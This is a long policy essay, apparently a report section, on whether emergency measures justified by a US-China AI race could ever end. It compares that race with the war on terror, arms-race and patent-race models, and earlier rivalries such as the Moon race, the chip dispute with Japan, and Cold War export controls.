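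Johnson wanted the war to have an end. He called war a "finite, extraordinary and unnatural state of affairs" and warned against accepting this one as the "new normal". He also insisted that the country was at war with an organized armed group, not an idea or a tactic. That definition at least gave the country an enemy it could defeat.

But the US government alone would decide whether the tipping point had come, largely on secret evidence, whereas an armistice requires both sides to agree. The enemy could also grow, because Johnson's definition included "associated forces", meaning organized armed groups that had joined al-Qaeda's fight against the United States or its partners. Defeating al-Qaeda itself would therefore not be enough to end the war if other groups had joined in the meantime.

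In May 2013, President Obama said that "this war, like all wars, must end" and that he hoped eventually to repeal the 2001 authorization. The next year, his administration relied on it to bomb the Islamic State, which had broken with al-Qaeda. The Manila Times (2015) recounted that by June 2015 terrorist groups had "metastasized" and Johnson, now secretary of homeland security, had to prepare the public for further rounds of conflict.

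This shows how hard it is for a president to act on a private judgment that a threat is nearly gone, because he will be blamed if he is wrong. It doesn't prove that the tipping point was a bad idea. The Islamic State was a real danger, and an official who had declared the war over in 2013 might have looked foolish a year later. A president deciding whether China still threatens America's lead in AI would face a similar risk.

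The courts didn't settle the matter. Moath al-Alwi, a Yemeni, had been held at Guantánamo Bay since 2002 when the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in June 2019. Justice Breyer, who had joined O'Connor's opinion in *Hamdi*, agreed that the Court could decline this petition but wrote that it was "past time" to confront the question *Hamdi* had left open. He warned that al-Alwi could spend the rest of his life in detention because he had been classed as an enemy combatant a generation earlier. The Biden administration sent al-Alwi to Oman in January 2025, after twenty-three years, without any court finding that the war had ended.

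The Taliban, which Johnson had listed among the groups the United States was fighting, signed an agreement with the American government in February 2020 under which American troops would leave Afghanistan. The last of them left in August 2021, and President Biden said that the war there was over. But the 2001 authorization stayed in force, since presidents had long been using it in other countries.

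### Which war authorizations are still law

The 2001 authorization was still law on its twenty-fifth anniversary in September 2026. Dixon (2026) argued in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations had stretched it to wage a worldwide war "without foreseeable end".

Goldsmith thinks it no longer matters very much. The United States holds few detainees now, and some terrorist threats have faded. Presidents have also developed theories under which the Constitution lets them use force without Congress, and Congress has approved much of the "forever war" through other laws. If he is right, repeal would achieve less for opponents than it seems to promise, because after twenty-five years the government has found other authority for much of what it wants to do. The investment controls on China have already begun to gain other legal authority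 in the same way.

Congress has repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war against Iraq. Trump signed the repeal on December 18, 2025, as part of the same defense law that contained the COINS Act. The repeal was a short passage on page 290 of the 3,086-page bill, according to FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group. The cease-fire in the first war had taken effect in April 1991, more than thirty-four years earlier. The American military mission in the second had formally ended in December 2011, though troops went back in 2014 to fight the Islamic State.

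The end of the fighting seems to have had little to do with the timing of the repeal effort. Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) traces the effort to a House vote in 2019 and says it gained momentum in 2020, after Trump cited the 2002 authorization as his authority for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. This surprising new use of the authorization alarmed members more than its age had. The House voted for repeal several times and the Senate did so in 2023, but no repeal became law. In 2025 the Senate accepted repeal by unanimous consent.

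By then the repeal was uncontroversial. Senator Todd Young, one of its sponsors, called it "legislative hygiene", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Young's amendment to NDAA becomes law, repeals military force against Iraq*. Congress had not repealed a war authorization since 1971. In the same months, Roll Call notes, both chambers rejected attempts to stop Trump's strikes on boats he said were carrying drugs. Congress apparently finds it much easier to take back a power when the president isn't using it.

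An older authorization also has an endpoint. In 1957 Congress approved the use of force to defend Middle Eastern countries against attack by any country "controlled by international communism". The law expires when the president determines that peace and security in the region are "reasonably assured". No president has done so, which is understandable given the region's history since. Congress's real concern was the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991, but the law survived because Congress had tied its expiry to peace in the Middle East. KSL's *Sen. Mike Lee spearheads effort to repeal the country's oldest military authorization* reports that members of Congress are still trying to repeal it.

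### Was wartime ever a clearly bounded period?

The legal historian Mary Dudziak argues in *War Time* (2012) that war has not been a temporary exception to normal peacetime, though Americans tend to think of it that way. She looks at the campaigns for which the military has awarded service medals, and once she counts the small wars along with the famous ones, the twentieth century has few years of peace. Even the Second World War is difficult to date, since the United States was helping one side well before Pearl Harbor and the legal state of war lasted into the 1950s.

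The official dates give her some support. Torreon found that reference works put victory over Japan on August 14, August 15 or September 2, 1945. For the Persian Gulf War, the rules on veterans' benefits gave a starting date of August 2, 1990 and, as of 2015, no end date. But Congress sometimes extends these periods so that more veterans qualify for pensions, which makes them poor evidence of how long anyone thought a war had lasted, or of how long a president kept his wartime powers.

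Dudziak's case is stronger for law than for ordinary experience. In August 1945, crowds knew the fighting had stopped and celebrated without waiting for a proclamation. But the Second World War is the best example for people who think wars have clear endings, and the American wars since then look much more like the ones she describes. People who say that an AI race is unlike a war usually have 1945 in mind, and the contrast mostly disappears if they compare the race with the war on terror instead.

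She also thinks the belief in a coming end does harm. People put up with restrictions because they expect normal life to resume, which makes it easier for a government to prolong them. This complicates the argument about AI, because if officials openly said that a race would last for decades, people would have less reason to wait for it to finish and might object at the start. A race without an endpoint could then make emergency measures harder to introduce, though also harder to remove. This depends on officials being candid about how long they expect the race to last, and a word like "emergency" suggests something short.

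### What opponents gain from an armistice

An armistice doesn't repeal emergency powers by itself, but it changes the argument over keeping them. In *Ludecke*, Frankfurter needed several pages to explain why a war could continue against a country that had surrendered, and Black could answer him with the president's own words. In *Woods*, the landlord persuaded one judge that peace had begun, and the government had to rely on the housing shortage. Both challenges failed, but the government had to give a different reason for keeping its powers than it had given for taking them, and judges and voters could examine the new reason. A president who continues an AI-race measure can give the same reason every year, and his opponents have no surrender or cease-fire to cite against him.

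Such a public fact probably helps most when Congress writes a law. In wartime, legislators can make a power expire when a peace treaty takes effect or when the president proclaims that hostilities are over. They have used such phrases before, and courts know how to interpret them. No equally familiar phrase exists for the end of an AI competition, so legislators would have to define what counts as the end as well as set a deadline.

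## Why might a capability race have no finish line?

A race has no finish line if there is always another advance worth making and the side that is behind can still make it. Both seem to be true of AI for now. The race could still end, since countries in earlier arms races ran out of money, settled their quarrels or gave up. But if it ends because one side gradually loses interest, there may be no clear date after which people can demand that the emergency measures be repealed.

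### The race that officials expect to win

American officials usually talk as if someone will win the AI race. The White House's *AI Action Plan* promises that "our Nation will win", and Arbel and Tokson note that the full plan likens this to winning the space race. When reporters asked Trump on September 13, 2026, whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Nine days later he said the country would keep racing to become the undisputed leader (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

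The race would end only if winning were a single event, but in the Irish remark, Trump treated winning both as a single event and as a lead that the country has to keep defending.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a more precise version, which spread among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT. They came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as the smartest people at most mental work, would arrive soon and suddenly. They also thought that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals. On this view, the United States had to stop China from getting there first, and restricting chips was the obvious way to do that. The race would therefore have a finish line and the restrictions would have an endpoint, at least in theory.

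This view also provides the best excuse for exceptional measures, because a government can reasonably ask people to put up with a lot for a few years if a rival might soon take a permanent prize. Arbel and Tokson think there is no such prize, and that an American lead in AI is "not qualitatively different from a lead in any other globally competitive industry". If they are right, AI-race measures have no endpoint, but those measures also have a weaker claim to be emergency measures. They would still have some claim, because even a temporary lead could decide a war that broke out while it lasted. But officials are inconsistent if they defend a measure by pointing to a finish line and then, when asked when the measure will end, reply that the competition is permanent.

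### Why a lead in AI may not last

Arbel and Tokson argue that there is no finish line, mainly because military capabilities accumulate. If one country builds a better system for finding weaknesses in enemy networks, the other can build one later, and both can then work on the next. They see only a few ways to win for good. A country could conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and keep watch forever, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted permanently. Each would require fighting a war or credibly threatening one, and they complain that officials who talk about "winning" don't admit this.

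Their other reason is that a leader's knowledge spreads to its competitors. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese companies had with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

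Sometimes a competitor only needs to know that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI kept the methods secret, but rivals could see that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model.

This is good evidence that a follower can reach a given step soon after the leader, but weaker evidence that a lead is worth little. A company that stays four months behind never closes the gap, and if AI progress speeds up, that gap will contain more progress than it used to. Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy, so it helps companies catch up more than it helps them get ahead.

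Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest patterns on chips. They explain that these leads depend on factories, huge investments and practical know-how that nobody can get from a research paper, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and people changing jobs. But the most advanced AI chips depend on this lithography, so AI competition includes one of their exceptions. A country could hold a lasting lead in chips even if its lead in models kept shrinking. That lead wouldn't be a finish line either, because the country would still have to keep improving its chips.

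### Several contests at once

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, makes a different objection in his Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He thinks the government is wrong to imagine "a single finish line and a single victor", because the two countries are competing in several areas and an edge in one doesn't automatically bring an edge in the others.

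In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races. Countries compete to invent the best AI, to bring it into their national security agencies, to use it throughout their economies, and to get the rest of the world to adopt their technology. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which Kahl thinks the United States should avoid.

The positions of the United States and China differ a lot from one race to another. In a podcast, Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Kahl estimated that the best Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones. He thought China was years behind in chips and computing power, and said the United States had about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI computing and China had 15 percent. In most of the other races, he thought China was much closer or already ahead,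 and he was most worried about robots and factories. In the article, he expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in some areas and neither wins outright.

If Kahl is right, a president could always find a race that isn't over. Even if American companies gained an unbeatable lead in language models, the government could still defend investment controls by pointing to Chinese robots. The Treasury's October proposal would already cover those robots, because it counts industrial robots as AI systems. An endpoint for one race would do little to end a measure that officials justify by "AI" in general.

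Declaring that the first country to pass a chosen test wins would give the race a finish line, but a government would have no reason to relax after crossing it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* grants that a race to a benchmark has a clear finish line and a single winner. In practice, the lead on benchmarks changes hands monthly and brings no durable advantage.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, also separates the race between the two superpowers from the race between a few companies. American labs would presumably keep trying to beat each other even if China dropped out. So rapid progress in AI isn't by itself evidence that the race with China is still going, though people could easily think it is.

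Kahl told Chivvis that Washington widely agrees on competing with China but has "no agreement about what the end state is". Kahl says Matt Pottinger, who worked in Trump's first White House, wants the United States to contain the Chinese Communist Party and wait for it to collapse, as it did with the Soviet Union. That would be a clear endpoint, but Kahl calls a policy that relies on it "infeasible and probably reckless". AI-race measures tied to that endpoint would also last until the Chinese government fell, which could take decades and has little to do with AI.

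### Races in numbers and races in quality

The idea that technology keeps restarting a race is older than the AI race. In *Arms Races* (1958), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished between quantitative races, in which countries build more of the same weapons, and qualitative races, in which they replace their weapons with better ones. He compared a quantitative race to a marathon of unknown length, which goes on until somebody is exhausted or starts a war, and a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line.

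Huntington's best example is the battleship. In the early 1900s Britain had 63 battleships of the older type and Germany had 26, a lead Germany had little hope of closing. Britain then introduced the Dreadnought, a ship armed only with big guns, which made the older ones obsolete. By 1908 Britain had authorized twelve of the new ships and Germany nine. Britain pulled ahead again over the next few years, but Huntington argued that it could never have done so if Germany had introduced an even better ship in 1909. He wrote that arms races are "always beginning, never ending" if innovation is fast enough.

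Huntington concluded that a country seldom loses a lead in numbers but always loses a lead in quality. Scientists working separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time, and the gap between rivals can shrink as the rivalry goes on. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but a hydrogen bomb only ten months after.

AI competition combines the two. A country can count its chips, data centers and power plants and build more of them, while new training methods resemble new weapons. Kahl's estimates fit Huntington's theory fairly well, since the American lead was longer in computing power than in models. Arbel and Tokson's account of o1 fits it too. They think o1 moved the contest away from computing power, where American companies were strong, and toward algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate.

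One of Huntington's reasons applies less well to AI. He thought a country could rarely exploit a breakthrough before its rival caught up, because a new weapon took years to go from design to mass production and news of it would leak in the meantime. An AI developer with enough chips can run many copies of a new model as soon as training ends. A lead of a few months might therefore be worth more in AI than in missiles.

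Huntington explained why countries in a race find it hard to say how much is enough. A country can aim for a fixed level of armament or for a level relative to a rival's. If every country had a fixed aim, he argued, there could be no arms races, because no country would need to respond to another. Similarly, a government that wanted AI good enough to protect its power grid could succeed and stop, but one that wants better AI than China can't be sure of stopping until China does. Huntington suspected that countries often state fixed aims to hide relative ones. "Reach AGI first" may be an example, because AGI sounds like a fixed goal but "first" makes it relative.

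### How arms races have ended

Huntington wrote that an arms race can end in war, in an agreement to call it off, or in victory for one side when its rival gives up. He thought a quantitative race was more likely than a qualitative one to reach one of these endings.

The historical record suggests that races without a finish line can still end. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, the editors added a table of the twelve earlier races on his list, and all twelve had ended. Five had led to war, three had led to arms control, and four had petered out. One of those four was a naval race between Britain and France in which both sides went from sail to steam and then to iron armor. France was ahead or level in ironclads from 1860 to 1865, but by 1866 Britain had nineteen to France's thirteen, and France stopped seriously trying to catch up.

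Huntington didn't explain how each race ended, so the editors relied on the judgment of Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others. Twelve cases are also too few to give reliable odds. One of the longest races on the list, between Britain and France, did end without a war or a treaty, even after two major changes in technology. But the races that petered out had lasted twenty years on average. It is also hard to name a day in the 1860s when a British citizen could have declared that race over, or to see how the government could have known that France wouldn't try again.

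### Economic models with and without a finish

Economists have studied races mainly by imagining companies that compete for a patent. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) considered a finite race, in which two players compete for a prize they can't share and the contest ends when one of them reaches a fixed finishing line. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all.

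If one company needs three more successful experiments to get a patent and another needs eight, the first can afford to speed up whenever the second does, because it has less left to pay for. The second company foresees this and saves its money, and the first then proceeds at whatever pace suits it. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* similarly finds that a follower drops out unless it has some hope of jumping ahead.

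When progress depends partly on luck, the follower has more reason to stay in the race. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader still tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with a fixed target, in which players also tried hardest when they were tied.

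Followers in real races don't always give up when these models predict they will. In the race to read the human genome, the company Celera Genomics started well behind the publicly funded Human Genome Project but finished a draft first, in 2000. Doraszelski (2003) argued that the existing models couldn't explain this.

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models an open-ended race between two companies that innovate repeatedly, where the lead is the difference in how many innovations each has made. A company invests when it is well ahead, hoping to get so far ahead that its lead will last. It also invests when it is behind, to regain the lead and to avoid falling hopelessly far back. Competition in this model is generally not fiercest when the companies are closest.

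The prize in a patent race leads a company that is comfortably ahead to relax, but in Hörner's open-ended race, a company may work hard because it is already well ahead. The American government acted similarly in November 2026, when it called the country the global leader and tightened its chip controls in the same announcement. This suggests that success in an open-ended race may give a government a reason to do more, though it doesn't prove that officials reasoned this way.

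A race without a last step can still become one-sided, with little competition. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, had people play such races in a laboratory. Small changes in the setup determined whether the theory predicted lasting competition or one entrenched leader. The players' behavior depended less on the setup, and in most versions of the game they drifted toward an entrenched leader.

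This is some evidence that open-ended races can die down without a finish line. But people playing for an experimenter's money can accept second place more easily than a country that fears for its security. An entrenched leader may also keep its restrictions because it believes they are holding the rival back.

Rivals might also stop because going on is too dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose technology becomes more profitable as they develop it but might cause a disaster that wipes out both. The paper suggests that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. For example, a company would carry on if further development raised its profits by 8 percent a year and the risk of disaster was 3 percent a year. Once the gain is no bigger than the risk, the company would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too.

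If each company can see the other's actions immediately, neither goes past this point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too. If news of a stop travels very slowly, the company that stops first may fall behind for a long time while the danger continues. It can then make sense for both to race forever, or at least until the disaster. In this model, whether an open-ended race stops can therefore depend on how quickly each side sees the other's actions. However, the model assumes that a company that stops can't start again, which is doubtful for a government with a large budget and many scientists.

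### Richardson's equations with numbers

Lewis Richardson, a British scientist who studied the arms race before the First World War, described such races with a pair of equations. A simplified version for two identical rivals says that each side's effort changes every year as follows:

change in own effort = (k × rival's effort) − (a × own effort) + g

Here *k* is how strongly each side reacts to the other's effort, *a* is how much the burden of its own effort holds it back, and *g* is a constant grievance, meaning hostility or ambition that would make it arm even if its rival did nothing.

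Let *a* and *g* both be 1, and let both sides start with no effort at all. The table gives the effort of each side for two values of *k*:

| Year | Effort if k = 0.5 | Effort if k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |

When *k* is 0.5, both sides settle at an effort of 2. At that level, the rival's effort adds 1, the cost of a side's own effort subtracts 2 and its grievance adds 1, so neither side's effort changes. When *k* is 1.2, each side reacts to its rival more strongly than its own costs restrain it, so effort grows without limit.

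In the settled case, each side's effort stays constant, but its capability can keep growing. If effort means research, and each year's research adds to what a country can already do, both sides gain 2 units of capability every year. After ten years each has gained 20 units and neither has pulled ahead. They could keep racing this way indefinitely.

A head start makes the race harder to judge. Suppose one country begins 5 units ahead and both keep up an effort of 2 units a year. The score is 25 to 20 after ten years and 105 to 100 after fifty. An official could accurately say that the lead is still 5 units and conclude that the restrictions are working. The official could also accurately say that the rival has gone from 80% of the leader's score to about 95%, and conclude that the country needs more restrictions.

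In Richardson's equations, a race can end if the two countries settle their quarrel, so that *g* falls to zero. When *k* = 0.5, effort then halves every year, from 2 to 1 to 0.5, and the race fades away. When *k* = 1.2, effort still rises, from 2 to 2.4 to 2.88, because each side keeps responding to the other's response. Better relations would end that race only if both governments also reacted less to each other.

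### What would make the race finite

The results of each of these models depend partly on its assumptions. In Richardson's model, rivals react mechanically, never change their habits, and can't build anything that wins the race. The runaway case also assumes unlimited money. A real country would reach a spending limit, but two countries spending all they can afford are still racing. The patent models have a finish because the economists put a single prize at the end. Hörner assumes that another innovation is always possible, and that a company that has fallen behind can still try for it.

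AI competition would end only if the side behind could no longer take another step that matters. One country might become able to stop the other from continuing, perhaps with AI that improves itself faster than anyone can follow. Or better AI might stop bringing much military or economic benefit, so that neither country cared about being slightly ahead. Arbel and Tokson note that diminishing returns are normal in technology, though they use the point to argue that followers will catch up. A country that could stop its rival would probably know it had won, but if the benefits only dwindled, each government could believe for years that the next advance might be the important one.

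## How did earlier technological rivalries end, and what became of their measures?

Three big technological rivalries of the late twentieth century ended, and people at the time mostly noticed within a few years. But the measures they produced rarely ended at the same time. Congress repealed one almost seven years before the United States won the race that prompted it. Presidents are still renewing another, nearly 35 years after the Soviet Union broke up.

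| Rivalry | What ended it | Measure | What became of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space race with the Soviet Union | Moon landing, July 1969 | Loyalty affidavit for student borrowers (1958) | Congress repealed it in October 1962 |
| Chip rivalry with Japan | American companies retook the lead in 1993 | Federal money for the Sematech consortium (from 1987) | Sematech gave it up after 1996 |
| Technology embargo on the Soviet bloc | Soviet Union dissolved, December 1991 | CoCom, the allies' export-control committee (1949) | Members closed it in March 1994 and set up a looser successor |
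| The same | The same | American export controls (in peacetime form since 1949) | Presidents kept them going by emergency, and Congress made them permanent in 2018 |

### The race to the Moon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The United States set up its civilian space agency, NASA, the next year, and in May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. The Moon race is probably the best example of a finite race between two governments. Anyone with a television could check whether the Americans had reached the goal, and hundreds of millions of people watched them do it on July 20, 1969.

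The Soviet Union didn't concede the race to the Moon. Its officials maintained that they had never been trying to land people there, and admitted only in 1989 that they had. Some historians date the end of the space race to July 1975, when an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. But it was clear who had reached the Moon first, whether or not Soviet officials agreed.

NASA's spending peaked three years before the Moon landing. It rose from about $0.7 billion in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966. By 1969 it had fallen to $4.3 billion, because engineers had already designed and built most of the equipment and the government also needed money for the Vietnam War. It was about $3.3 billion in 1974. NASA cancelled three planned Moon missions in 1970, and President Nixon turned down proposals to go on to Mars.

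The Moon landing took away the best argument for reversing NASA's budget cuts, which had already begun. Congress has to approve NASA's funding every year, so its supporters have to keep finding reasons for it. A legal restriction is easier to keep, since it stays in force until its opponents put together a majority.

### A loyalty test for students

Sputnik also led Congress to create the first federal loan program for college students. In the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, Congress found that "the present emergency" demanded better education, especially in science, mathematics and foreign languages. Congress presented the program as an exception, though the Act did not formally declare an emergency. The Act affirmed that states and local communities must keep control of public education. Maher recounts in *Divided by Loyalty* that moderate conservatives who disliked federal involvement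 in education accepted the bill as a limited investment in national security.

Congress planned to phase out the loans. It authorized money for new borrowers until June 1962 and, for the next four years, only enough to let existing borrowers finish their studies. By the end of September 1966, colleges were to split what remained in their loan funds with the government.

In the last minutes of the Senate's deliberations, Senator Karl Mundt added a loyalty test, which the Senate accepted without debate. Each student had to take an oath of allegiance and sign an affidavit stating that they did not believe in, belong to or support any organization that taught the overthrow of the government by force or illegal means.

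According to Maher, 32 colleges refused to join the loan program, and 166 others protested but took the money. Kennedy, then a senator, called the requirement "distasteful, humiliating, and unworkable" for those who had to administer it. Senator Strom Thurmond replied that nobody was forcing students to borrow. Kennedy's attempts to repeal the requirement failed in Congress. As president, he signed a two-year extension of the Act in October 1961. In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing an Education Bill* (1961), he said he signed it "with extreme reluctance" and complained that it left out improvements he had asked for.

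Congress repealed the affidavit a year later with little fuss. Senator Wayne Morse attached the repeal to a bill about the National Science Foundation while the Senate was hurrying through minor business, and the House agreed by a unanimous voice vote (The Harvard Crimson, 1962). Kennedy signed it on October 16, 1962. That morning, his national security adviser had told him that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba.

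The timing was a coincidence, since Congress had voted before the news came. Still, Congress dropped a measure adopted because of the rivalry when the rivalry was about as dangerous as it ever became and the Moon race was undecided. No endpoint prompted the repeal. The affidavit annoyed college presidents and professors, who were respected and well organized, and nobody could point to a Soviet spy it had caught.

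In its place, *Public Law 87-835* (1962) required fellowship applicants to list their criminal convictions. A member of a registered Communist organization who knowingly applied for a loan could go to prison for five years. Students also still had to take the oath. But the law loosened the rules for nearly all of them, because they no longer had to swear that they didn't hold certain beliefs.

The repeal is evidence against the claim that nothing ends a measure while a race is still going. How strong that evidence is depends on whom a measure burdens. Opponents of an AI-race measure could do what the colleges did if the measure affected many influential people in their daily work, but the investment controls on China affect rather few.

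The loans long outlived the emergency. Congress extended them, took "Defense" out of their name in 1972 and later renamed them Perkins Loans. By then they were meant to help students who were short of money, a purpose unrelated to Sputnik. They ended on September 30, 2017 because Congress failed to act, according to *Perkins Loans*, a page by NAICU, an association of private colleges. That was 59 years after the "present emergency" and 48 years after the Moon landing.

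### The chip rivalry with Japan

The contest with Japan over semiconductors had no defined endpoint, but the industry's published sales figures showed which country was ahead. Japanese companies overtook American ones in the mid-1980s and held about half of the world market by 1988. American chip makers complained that the Japanese were selling memory chips abroad below cost while buying few foreign chips at home. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that American weapons would soon depend on foreign suppliers.

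The two governments signed an agreement in September 1986. Japan promised to stop the below-cost sales and to help foreign companies sell more chips in Japan, and a confidential side letter mentioned a foreign market share of more than 20 percent within five years. The following spring, Reagan decided that Japan wasn't keeping its promises and imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and power tools.

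The agreement expired in July 1991. Japanese companies still led in worldwide sales and the foreign share of their home market was still below the 20 percent target, so the governments signed another five-year agreement, this time stating the target publicly. Foreign companies reached the target at the end of 1992, and American companies overtook Japanese ones in worldwide sales in 1993. When the second agreement expired in July 1996, the governments replaced it with a much weaker one that had no market-share target and mostly provided for meetings between the two industries.

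Officials therefore faced the same decision twice. They kept the measure when the figures were bad for American companies and ended most of it when the figures were good.

Federal funding for Sematech ended in the same year. Fourteen American companies had founded the consortium in 1987 to improve their manufacturing, and the Defense Department paid about half the cost, roughly $100 million a year. In 1994 Sematech's board decided to stop taking federal money after 1996. Companies seldom turn down a subsidy, so this is fairly good evidence that chip makers thought the danger had passed. But giving up the money also made it easier for them to bring in foreign partners, which they soon did.

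Hardly anyone in 1993 could have known that Japan's decline would last. Its stock market had crashed in 1990, but Americans were still buying books about Japanese economic dominance. South Korean companies were taking over the market for memory chips, and American companies had moved into more profitable processors. By the late 2010s Japanese companies had only about a tenth of the world chip market. The officials who let the agreement expire in 1996 didn't have to foresee any of this, because they only had to look at current sales figures on a date they had fixed five years earlier.

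The US-Japan chip rivalry is an encouraging case for anyone who wants AI-race measures to end, but its measures were easier to end. Japan was a military ally that depended on American protection, so by making a mistake the United States would have lost sales and some security of supply. Both governments also accepted the market figures after some arguing over how to count, and no comparable figure exists for AI capability. The 1986 agreement was with Japan alone, so American officials couldn't keep using it when South Korea became the main competitor in memory chips.

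### CoCom and its successor

The United States and its main European allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep technology from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. They acted together because an American embargo would have achieved little if the Soviets could buy the same machines from American allies. Any member could block a sale by another.

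The Cold War's end can be dated in several ways, but it was clearly over by 1992. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The next month, President George H. W. Bush told Congress that America had won. CoCom's members had begun relaxing their export-control lists in 1990, and they closed the committee on March 31, 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

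In this case a rivalry ended publicly, without an armistice or a treaty of surrender, and the allies gave up a measure in response. But they were responding to the collapse of the rival state, which Kahl thinks American policy can't count on in China's case.

The allies kept controlling many of the same goods under their national laws while they negotiated a replacement. They approved the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, and Russia joined at the start. The arrangement is much looser than the body it replaced, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). Its 42 members share information about sales and agree on lists of sensitive goods, but none can block another's exports.

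The allies also changed the purpose of the controls. CoCom restricted sales to communist countries, so it lost its purpose when most of them stopped being communist. The milder Wassenaar guidelines that replaced it are meant to prevent "destabilizing accumulations" of weapons, and are not formally aimed at "any state or group of states". Because the danger of such accumulations will exist for as long as countries buy arms, the guidelines have no endpoint.

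### An emergency about an expired law

American export controls began before the Cold War. Congress let the president restrict exports of military equipment in 1940 and added civilian goods when the country entered the Second World War. After the war, Congress declared a general policy to "eliminate emergency wartime controls", according to the Congressional Research Service. But it kept the export controls, with expiry dates, because legislators feared that heavy demand for American goods from Europe and East Asia, which were in ruins, would cause inflation.

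By 1949 that reason was fading, but rivalry with the Soviet Union had become a stronger one. The Export Control Act of that year was due to expire in 1951, but by then the Korean War had begun. Congress renewed the law seven times by 1965, with hardly any changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*. After the Soviet collapse, officials redirected the controls toward preventing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and later toward China. The main reason for these controls disappeared twice, first when a war ended and then when a rivalry ended, and each time the government had another reason available.

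The controls loosened, but not at either of those endings. In 1969 Congress replaced a near-embargo on the Soviet bloc with a milder law, and in 1977 it declared that being communist should no longer determine whether a country faced restrictions. Relations with Moscow had improved, and American exporters were complaining that they lost sales to European and Japanese companies with fewer restrictions. As with the colleges, people hurt by the measures got Congress to act while the rivalry continued.

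From the late 1970s, Congress increasingly let the export-control law lapse before renewing it. President Ford kept the controls going in 1976 under a wartime trade law from 1917, and his successors used IEEPA. President Clinton did so in August 1994, five months after CoCom closed. The immediate reason was that Congress hadn't passed a bill to extend or replace the 1979 export-control law. In his order, *Continuation of Export Control Regulations* (1994), he found that unrestricted foreign access to American goods and technology was an unusual and extraordinary threat "in light of the expiration" of that law.

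This emergency had an unusually clear endpoint, since Congress only had to pass the bill. In November 2000, Congress extended the old law until August 2001. President George W. Bush ended the emergency on April 4, 2001, in the White House's *Termination of Emergency Authority for Certain Export Controls* (2001), citing the extension. He kept every rule in force under the revived law, so exporters would have noticed no difference.

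The extension was due to run out on August 20. On August 17, Bush declared a second emergency on nearly the same grounds, in an order that the Federal Register published as *Continuation of Export Control Regulations* (2001).

Congress then came close to passing a proper replacement. The Senate approved one by 85 votes to 14 on September 6, 2001, five days before the September 11 attacks. Two House committees heavily amended the House version, which never reached a floor vote. The Congressional Research Service describes two camps that had been blocking each other for years, one eager to help exporters and the other worried about security. The emergency probably made the deadlock easier to tolerate, since exporters still needed licenses and officials still had their powers, so neither camp had to give way. Apart from the ten-month extension, the controls relied on emergency powers for almost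 24 years.

In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date and now supports the chip controls. Two of its purposes, listed in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), are to "preserve the qualitative military superiority of the United States" and to maintain American leadership in science and technology. The act tells officials to use controls "only to the extent necessary", which could restrain them in a particular case, but preserving superiority, like sustaining AI dominance, is a goal that can never be completed.

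Presidents have continued the emergency even though the gap in the law had been filled. President Biden did so in 2024 and President Trump in 2025, each through a Federal Register notice titled *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2024; 2025). A U.S. House of Representatives document (2026) records another continuation in August 2026, 25 years after the emergency began.

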